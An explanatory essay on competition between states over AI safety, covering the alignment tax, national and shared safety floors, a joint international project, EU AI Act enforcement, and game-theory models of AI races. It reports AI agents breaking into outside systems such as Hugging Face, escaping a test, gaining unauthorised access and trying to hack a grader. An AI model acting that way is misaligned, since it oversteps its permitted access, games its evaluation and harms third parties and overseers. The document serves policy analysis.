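# Competition between states over AI safety: national rules, shared standards and a joint project

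## The argument and the terms it uses

States compete over AI safety when each fears that requiring its own AI companies to be careful will give companies elsewhere an advantage. Careful development takes time and money. A government can force every company under its law to spend both, but its laws mostly don't apply abroad, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems are mainly in two rival countries, the United States and China. Some writers conclude that national laws can't fix this and the rivals will have to merge their most advanced AI work into one international project. Others think an agreed minimum standard would be enough, or that the fear is exaggerated.

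AI safety work aims to prevent two main dangers. People may misuse an AI system, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or the system may escape its developers' control and pursue goals that nobody gave it. Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at the rival company OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage, and that commercial competition makes such risks worse.

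A frontier developer is a firm or state body that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. In December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. China's field is more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese labs have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

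### The alignment tax

In a hypothetical case, two companies finish training comparable models in the same week of January. The first spends three months testing its model. Its staff look for ways the model could help someone make a weapon, check whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched, and fix the problems they find. The second releases its model at once. By April, it has had three months of sales and has spent the money on chips for its next model. The first company's model may behave better, but many customers have already chosen the second company's.

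The first company has paid an alignment tax, which is the extra time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines the tax slightly more narrowly, as the added cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that talk, Christiano said the tax comes from a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and having one that is competent, and that tension is the main reason to compromise.

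AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes cost, date and performance, and a safety measure can set a developer back on any of them. The careful company's most visible loss is on date, because it ships three months later, in April. It loses on cost because it has to pay for testers and computing time. It may also lose on performance if the repairs make the model refuse harmless requests or do its job less well. How much each loss matters depends on the competition. The delay matters most if the first product to market takes most of the customers, while the testing budget matters more if buyers care mainly about price. AI Impacts notes that most competitions involve all three to some degree.

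Developers do sometimes give up commercial advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. He is describing his own company, but his account at least shows the kind of sacrifice at issue.

According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with the tax. One is to reduce it by finding cheaper ways to build safe systems. The other is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by helping a group of them pay together. A technical advance that brought the tax close to zero would make the competition between states much less intense. Until someone finds one, the problem is getting rivals to pay at the same time.

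### Ways to make everyone pay

A national floor is a minimum safety requirement that one government imposes on every developer under its law. If both companies in the example are American, and American law requires three months of testing before release, both release in April and neither gains on the other. Amodei's November essay outlines such a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI systems may take over the work of building their successors.

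Now move the second company to China. The American rule no longer touches it, and the January release goes ahead.

A multinational floor is a minimum safety requirement that several states agree on and each enforces at home. The United States and China would each write the three-month test into their own law and enforce it on their own companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency to harmonise such national rules and monitor compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

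Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each state accepts the other's safety approval as its own. Many countries treat foreign driving licences this way. The two governments could keep different tests, and a model that passed in one country could be sold in the other without being tested again. Unlike a multinational floor, which sets a minimum requirement, mutual recognition does not specify how demanding each country's test must be.

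A joint project is one organisation, owned or overseen by several states, that develops frontier AI in place of their separate efforts. The organisation that builds the model also decides how long to test it, and no competitor releases a model in the meantime. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a version aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Under Forethought's definition of an international project, several governments must sponsor the project and have a meaningful say in overseeing it. A company with foreign investors would not qualify, nor would a research partnership that leaves each country's own developers running.

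### Racing, leads and cheating

All these arrangements try to stop cross-border racing, which means cutting safety work for fear that a developer under another government will get ahead. If an American company skips its tests because it believes a Chinese rival is about to release a model, it has raced, even if the rival was nowhere near ready.

A lead is the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. A company six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still release first, which a company one month ahead can't do. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used this idea to argue for American racing, saying that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work at the decisive moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple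 Risk of an AI Race* and dispute it, objecting among other things that Washington has shown little interest in using a lead for safety.

A state that makes an agreement with a rival risks being cheated. Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping its promise. People can do this on site. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's, as some supervisors already have in banks. Verification can also be technical. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor can detect this without seeing what the chip is computing.

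Breakout is leaving an agreement, openly or in secret, and gaining a decisive advantage before others can respond. A state might agree to the three-month test and hold its well-known companies to it, while training a stronger, untested model in a hidden data centre. The damage this could do depends on how quickly AI can improve once it starts doing AI research. If progress is slow, other states have time to notice and catch up. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems so fast that one state pulls decisively ahead. They also report the view that espionage would soon erode that advantage.

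### The five premises

With these terms the case for merging runs as follows.

1. Whoever pays the alignment tax alone falls behind.
2. A national floor removes that penalty between firms under one law.
3. It leaves the penalty between states.
4. A joint project would remove it there as well, by turning rivals into one developer.
5. No cheaper or more credible arrangement would do the same.

The conclusion is that rival states must merge their frontier AI development. The premises come from different writers, several of whom would reject the conclusion. Premises 3 and 5 are the most disputed.

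Premise 1 generalises the example of the two companies. Rendall and colleagues say that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building safe AGI, so those willing to drop safety may get there first. Amodei agrees that a race to the bottom is real, but he also describes pressure in the other direction. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei reports that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. On this account, a careful developer makes up part of its disadvantage through talent and reputation, but Premise 1 requires only that it doesn't make up all of it.

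Premise 2 depends on the fact that competitors care about their relative position. A three-month delay for every competitor does not change their order. Voluntary promises are weaker, because a firm that breaks one gains on the firms that keep it. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that governance below the state level falls short when the rewards of harmful behaviour outweigh the disapproval it attracts, as they expect with AI. They consider nationally enforced standards promising for governing how companies deploy AI, but less viable during a race to the bottom.

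That qualification leads to premise 3, which contains a legal point and a claim about pressure. The legal point, which few people would contest, is that an American testing rule does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. The claim about pressure is that this gap in coverage is wide enough to change what people do, lawmakers as much as companies. A legislature that expects its own firms to fall behind may weaken the national floor or never pass one, and premise 2 depends on that floor. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind. Amodei raised a similar worry in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, given the economic and military value at stake, and that only very strong evidence of danger would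 hold them back.

Critics of premise 3 question how large the pressure is. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, too little to matter much given America's large advantage in computing power. Rendall and colleagues question whether China is in the race that Americans describe. They find little sign in Beijing's public words or conduct of a drive to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before the United States, and they warn that talk of a race could provoke one. By contrast, the Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models even while they voice concern about them. Both accounts can be true, since a country may compete hard over AI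 products without staking everything on superintelligence.

Premise 4 depends on who joins. A single developer has nobody to race. Forethought counts this as one attraction of an international project, since a monopoly on AGI could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misaligned systems. But the most detailed proposals start with the United States and its allies. China is not a founding member in Forethought's plan, though it may join later, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of an American-led partnership. A merger among allies would end the racing between them, but premise 4 holds as stated only if their rival also joins the project or stops its own frontier development.

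The "must" in the conclusion depends on premise 5. The first four premises show at most that a joint project would work, and a reader could accept all of them and still prefer a multinational floor, if states could agree on one and trust each other to enforce it. Defending premise 5 requires showing that floors and mutual recognition either leave too much of the penalty in place or encourage too much cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer some support. They find no clear case in which major powers limited work on a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it, and they expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits on separate national programmes, though possibly with some loss of sovereignty. Even so, they think it is too soon to say which regime is most feasible. Forethought favours a joint project only tentatively, and its main hesitations,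 about bureaucracy and the concentration of power, come from comparing the project with private companies under good regulation.

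## What one country's law can equalize

According to premise 2, a national minimum safety standard removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful when a firm's rivals are subject to the same law. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that is true.

Suppose each of the two companies, A and B, can be careful and test its new model for three months, or be hasty and release it at once. Each outcome gives each company a payoff, a number that sums up everything the company cares about, including its own losses if something goes badly wrong. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both are hasty, each gets 2, since neither gains on the other and both run a higher risk of an accident. If only one is hasty, it gets 4 and its careful rival gets 1.

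If firm B is careful, firm A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 from being careful and 2 from rushing. Rushing is better for A by 1 in either case, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore rush and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now let a government fine hasty firms. A firm deciding whether to rush will weigh the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *F*. Against a careful rival, haste now brings 4 − *pF*, compared with 3 for care. Against a hasty rival it brings 2 − *pF*, compared with 1. Care is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

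*pF* > 1.

If the government catches one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 4, and if it catches one in ten, more than 10. A fine below 1 fails even if the government catches every offender.

The table shows the payoffs with an expected penalty of 2. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | No law | Law covers A and B | Law covers only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
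| A careful, B hasty | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A hasty, B careful | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Both hasty | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| What the firms choose | Both hasty | Both careful | A careful, B hasty |

When the law covers both firms, both are careful and each gets 3. Neither has to trust the other, because being careful is the better choice even if the rival cheats. Each also does better than it did without the law, which is one reason a company might ask a government to regulate its industry.

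When the law doesn't cover B, A still has to be careful, because rushing would now leave it with even less. B has no such reason to be careful, so it rushes. A gets 1, down from 2 with no law, and B gets 4. A government that cared only about A's payoff would repeal the law. A real government also cares about the people an accident at A would hurt, so it may keep the law, but the table shows why A would lobby against it.

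These numbers are only an illustration, and other payoffs produce other games, including some in which firms are careful without any law. A larger prize also requires a larger penalty. If being the only hasty firm were worth 7 instead of 4, the expected penalty would have to exceed 4. A fine that works for ordinary products may therefore fail when companies expect an enormous prize for coming first. The same rule can also burden some firms more than others. Three months of testing takes a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's, so a minimum standard can change the firms' ranking even if all of them obey it.

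Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the prisoner's dilemma with a coordination problem, in which everyone mainly wants to follow the same standard and professional norms may be enough. They argue that a prisoner's dilemma may require rewards and sanctions, along with some incentive to take part, so that developers outside the rules do not race ahead.

Competition between two firms is domestic, in the sense that premise 2 needs, if one authority can catch and punish both of them for the same act, even if one has its headquarters in Beijing. Otherwise, they belong in the table's last column. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also distinguish the two kinds of racing, counting corporate racing as a drawback of light regulation and an arms race as a drawback of a project run by the American government. Such a project could end the racing among American companies and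 still make the race with China worse.

### Where the penalty comes from

A state can create the penalty because the same law applies to all the rivals in its territory. It can inspect them, fine them and keep their products off its market. The European Union's AI Act works in much the same way, although the EU is not a single country. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

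The chance of detection is hard to judge, but there are reasons to think it is low. The evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, Gao writes. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes another incident, in May, when OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. The Act required OpenAI to report that incident, and Brussels has admitted that the company did not. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on other firms' models, and from whistleblowers.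 These channels may raise the chance of detection more cheaply than hiring inspectors.

The fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of sales. If skipping three months of tests would earn a firm more than that in extra profit, one such fine won't deter it, even if the firm is certain to be caught.

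The Commission's control over market access is a stronger threat than its fines. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A large firm that makes more than 3% of its sales in Europe would lose more revenue in a year without European customers than it would pay in the maximum fine. Removing one model may have less effect. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut that model down and is using a different one.

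All these powers work better on companies than on governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states often break treaties, while firms are legally required to follow the rules. They add that even countries well behind in AI can fine a company like Google billions of dollars.

### The hard cases

A foreign firm that sells into the regulated market is the easiest of the hard cases. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The European Commission (2025) lists many ways of doing so, such as offering the model through a cloud service, a mobile app or an API (a connection that lets customers' own software use it). A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there first. So when an American and a Chinese company compete for customers in Paris, the same law covers both, and neither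 gains an edge there by breaking it. But the Chinese company can start selling in Asia in January and wait until April, after the tests, to sell in Europe. It can also stay out of Europe altogether, and if it has no customers there, the threat of losing them has little effect.

Suppose the Chinese company keeps its best model in-house and uses it to write code and design the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment, and European law mostly does not reach it. The EU AI Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Whether the Act covers a finished model that a company uses only in-house is an open question, according to the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Several readings would cover such models, but all of them require some connection to the EU.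 The company would have to use the system there, have staff there who use it, or send its output there. A laboratory in Hangzhou that keeps everything in China would meet none of these conditions.

This gap matters because a company's best model is often one it has not released. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public did, and cites an estimate by the research group METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. A company can also use an internal model to speed up its AI research, so this may be where companies gain the most from rushing.

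A developer's home government can close the gap. California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so the state is well placed to enforce the rule on them.

Regulators and lawyers in Europe are already arguing over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in the summer of 2026. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites press reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers say the research exemption puts testing beyond the Office's powers. The Commission, however, told Soares that a provider's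 duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that lawyers have reached no consensus, and called the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on the market.

Both sides may be partly right. Pistillo warns against confusing what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers with whether the Act covers a model that the provider never releases. A firm preparing a European launch could therefore have duties during training that a firm with no such plans would not have. The exemption for testing also excludes tests in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that a test falls into this category if an agent gets loose in another company's systems, even if nobody intended that to happen.

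When a firm moves abroad to escape a rule, its former home country can still regulate what the firm sells there if the law covers imports, as the European one does. But that country can no longer directly regulate how the firm trains its models or uses them internally. A frontier developer would still need suppliers after moving, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that frontier training needs enormous computing power, that few companies provide it, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. The United States has used foreign chipmakers' dependence on American design software to enforce its export controls. A government with similar influence over suppliers would keep some influence over a developer that left.

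State laboratories raise a different problem, because the government that writes the rules may exempt itself. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar exemption in older rules, some of which prohibit research on biological and chemical weapons unless a government is doing it to develop countermeasures. Removing the exemption would have limited effect, because defence establishments are secretive, so violations are harder to detect, and a fine on a state laboratory mostly moves public money from one budget to another. Even if civilian firms slow down, a rival government may suspect that the military laboratory has not.

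This problem could grow. Companies, not governments, are currently building the most advanced AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this makes AI easier to regulate than nuclear weapons were. But they warn that governments may try to catch up once they notice how far behind the companies they are, and that setting up a regulatory regime could itself draw governments' attention to the gap.

The law applies least neatly to open-weight models from abroad. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public site for download in Europe counts as placing it on the market there. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, including appointing a representative, but it does not exempt models that pose a systemic risk, as the law firm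 Freshfields explains. That category mainly covers models about as capable as the most advanced ones.

The foreign developer can also escape the duties by stating clearly that nobody may distribute or use the model in Europe. If a European company builds it into a product there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The duties then fall on a firm that did not train the model and may be unable to do the safety work that the developer skipped. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theory model to show that a weak safety rule that applies only to companies adapting a general-purpose model can make the final product less safe, because the original developer leaves more of the safety work to them. Regulators also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

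### Deployment and development

In most of these cases, the law works better on what a company sells than on what it builds. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish deployment, meaning how people use a technology, from development. They think national standards suit deployment because a country that sets them gets much of the benefit itself, whatever its neighbours do. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, they write, Americans are the ones worse off.

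Development is different if a country can gain economic or military power by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare restricting only one's own country to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. They also find it telling that the EU, which pioneered national standards, trails far behind the United States and China in AI. They don't blame its rules for the gap, but they think such rules could make it harder for European firms to catch up. The French developer Mistral made that argument when lobbying for looser rules on general-purpose models.

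Development should be the easier stage to police because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than can run one. A government could monitor a handful of companies, but it has no assurance that a rival government is doing the same.

Privacy is also a convenient example for their argument because when an American company mishandles Americans' data, most of the harm stays in the United States. But someone could use a model released in one country to attack a hospital's computers in another, so a country's strict deployment rules don't fully protect it from lax rules elsewhere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that national standards still reduce the risks from the firms they cover, and that they work better when the countries developing the technology are aligned, which the United States and China are not.

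## Game models of a race between states

Rival states may need an authority to punish cheating, or they may only need to see what the other side is doing, depending on what a state gains if it alone cheats. In the payoff table for companies A and B, a hasty firm with a careful rival got 4. Suppose A and B are now states, and a rushed AI system could cause a disaster that hits both, so a state that rushes alone gets only 2.5. The other payoffs stay the same.

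| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A hasty | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 2.5 from haste, so it prefers care. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from care and 2 from haste, so it prefers haste. Mutual care is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone, but so is mutual haste. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will help.

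In the prisoner's dilemma, state A would cheat even if it knew that state B was being careful. Preventing this requires a penalty for cheating, but no court can impose one on a superpower. In the stag hunt, A cheats only if it fears that B will, so assuring A that B will be careful is enough to prevent it.

The assurance doesn't have to be complete. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, care is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) and haste is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Care is better when *q* is above two-thirds. In general, a state should be careful when

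*q* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)],

where *R* is the payoff when both are careful, *P* when both are hasty, *T* for rushing alone and *S* for being careful alone. The worse it is to be careful alone, the more assurance a state needs. If *S* fell from 1 to −2, A would have to be 89% sure of B.

### When a race becomes a stag hunt

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works out how likely disaster must be to turn one game into the other. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A state that builds it alone gains *W* if the system stays under control and loses *D* if it doesn't, which happens with probability *p*. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint when

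*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

*p* has to exceed 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But greater harm does raise the trust a state needs before it will hold back. If the chance of disaster is 20%, disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and losing the race is as bad as winning is good, each state must be at least 44% sure that the other will hold back. If losing is five times as bad, it must be at least 71% sure.

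The essay argues that company leaders already think disaster likely enough to make the race a stag hunt, since Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the odds at 10% or more. But governments sign the treaties, and their estimates may differ.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI eventually, so the choice is closer to one about safety standards than one about whether to build AGI at all. When the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

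### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of an American crash programme usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing self-defeating.

The first danger they describe is war. If superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. The United States could escape that risk if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too large to hide easily. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Keeping Chinese spies from stealing the research would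 preserve the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

The second danger is loss of control. The winning system would have to improve extremely fast to outclass every other military and every other AI system, leaving its developers little time to adapt their methods of control. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, including the liberal democracy that an American project is meant to protect.

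Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would rather not race if it trusted its rival not to, so they call the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. With the payoffs given here, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. This fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

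That result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman also treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome, as bad as losing control of the AI. If holding back alone were worth −10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be 58% sure that its rival would also hold back. In their example of how trust can fail, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, so it goes ahead.

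The threat of war may also be weaker than they suggest. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they think a government might take that risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The danger to democracy falls mainly on citizens. A leader who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power, and racing alone could still be that leader's best outcome.

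The argument also applies only to a race for a decisive weapon, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from the general competition for technological advantage. A government that waives three months of tests so that its companies can win customers is taking part in the general competition, which may still be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Choosing how careful to be

Governments can also be partly careful. In *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 report later published as a journal article, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this by letting each competitor choose its own level of safety.

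1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely.

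The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and risk-taking decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues first assume that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They think this resembles AI research, where people know their resources but not how hard the problem is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

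*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If the formula gives a value above 1, every team is completely safe. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving enmity has the same effect in this formula as halving the number of teams, so these two teams would be completely safe without merging if their enmity were 0.5.

When teams learn more about capabilities, the danger grows. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

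| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, so an inspection scheme could do harm if it revealed the rival's progress. In a stag hunt, however, each side needs to know how careful the other is to be assured that it will cooperate.

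### Adding a floor or a merger

Armstrong and colleagues do not model a minimum safety standard, but their equations can easily include one. The next table covers two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1 and a minimum safety level of 0.8.

| | A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
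| Floor on A only | 0.8 | 0.69 | 39% | 27% |
| Floor on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| A and B merge | 1 | 1 | (no race) | 0% |

The floor on A alone makes B more careful too, because a slower rival is less of a threat. A wins less often, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31 because a disaster is less likely. In the earlier table for two companies, a law that covered only A left A worse off. The results differ because B can become slightly more careful here, whereas in the table it could only be careful or hasty.

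This result holds only if the states don't know how their capabilities compare. Suppose everyone knows that A is ahead by 0.1. With no floor, A chooses a safety level of 0.1 and wins, at a 90% risk of disaster. If a floor of 0.8 binds only A, B can win by choosing a level just under 0.7. The risk falls to about 30%, but A is certain to lose. If the floor binds both, A can win with a level just under 0.9, and the risk is about 10%. A government whose companies have a narrow, well-known lead therefore has the most to lose by regulating alone.

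Merging all the teams into a single team removes all the danger in the model, because competition is the only source of danger. The only disadvantage of safety to a team is a lower chance of coming first, so a team without rivals chooses complete safety. A real joint project could still be impatient or incompetent, or leave another developer outside. Under the table's assumptions, merging three teams into two lowers the risk only from 67% to 50%.

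Merging teams can even raise the risk. When skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and they are more likely to win when they have fewer rivals. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, merging five teams into two raises the risk from 1.3% to 3%.

### Is enmity higher between states?

A company that loses to a domestic competitor can still go to court, and its investors can buy shares in the winner. A state has no court above it, and a rival with a decisive military advantage could dictate its laws. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control of the AI, which is an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. Enmity between companies should usually be lower, although two bitter commercial rivals might dislike each other's success more than two allied governments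 would.

Role-playing is the closest thing to a test of these models. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

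This pattern is consistent with higher enmity between states than between companies. But companies also raced one another, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The games show more clearly which side companies took than how much they minded losing. Players may also have acted out what they thought American and Chinese officials would do, and the findings are based on the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who helped write the paper. A better test would have similar people play the same race, with some told they run companies and others told they run governments.

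Enmity may be higher between states, but it can change. The facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that guaranteed Western states' autonomy. If a state believed such a guarantee, losing would seem less bad, so enmity (*e*) would fall even without a merger. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

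### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a rival's victory is at worst as bad as a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be far worse than a rival's victory. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a state that pauses has no chance of causing one.

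A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both sides *C*. The number *σ* measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence: the larger it is, the less a given lead or burst of speed affects who wins. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* > (*W* / 0.15) × [1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)] × *L* − 1,

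where *L* is the state's chance of losing if both pause. A second, usually higher threshold tells a state when to pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these values of *C*.

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
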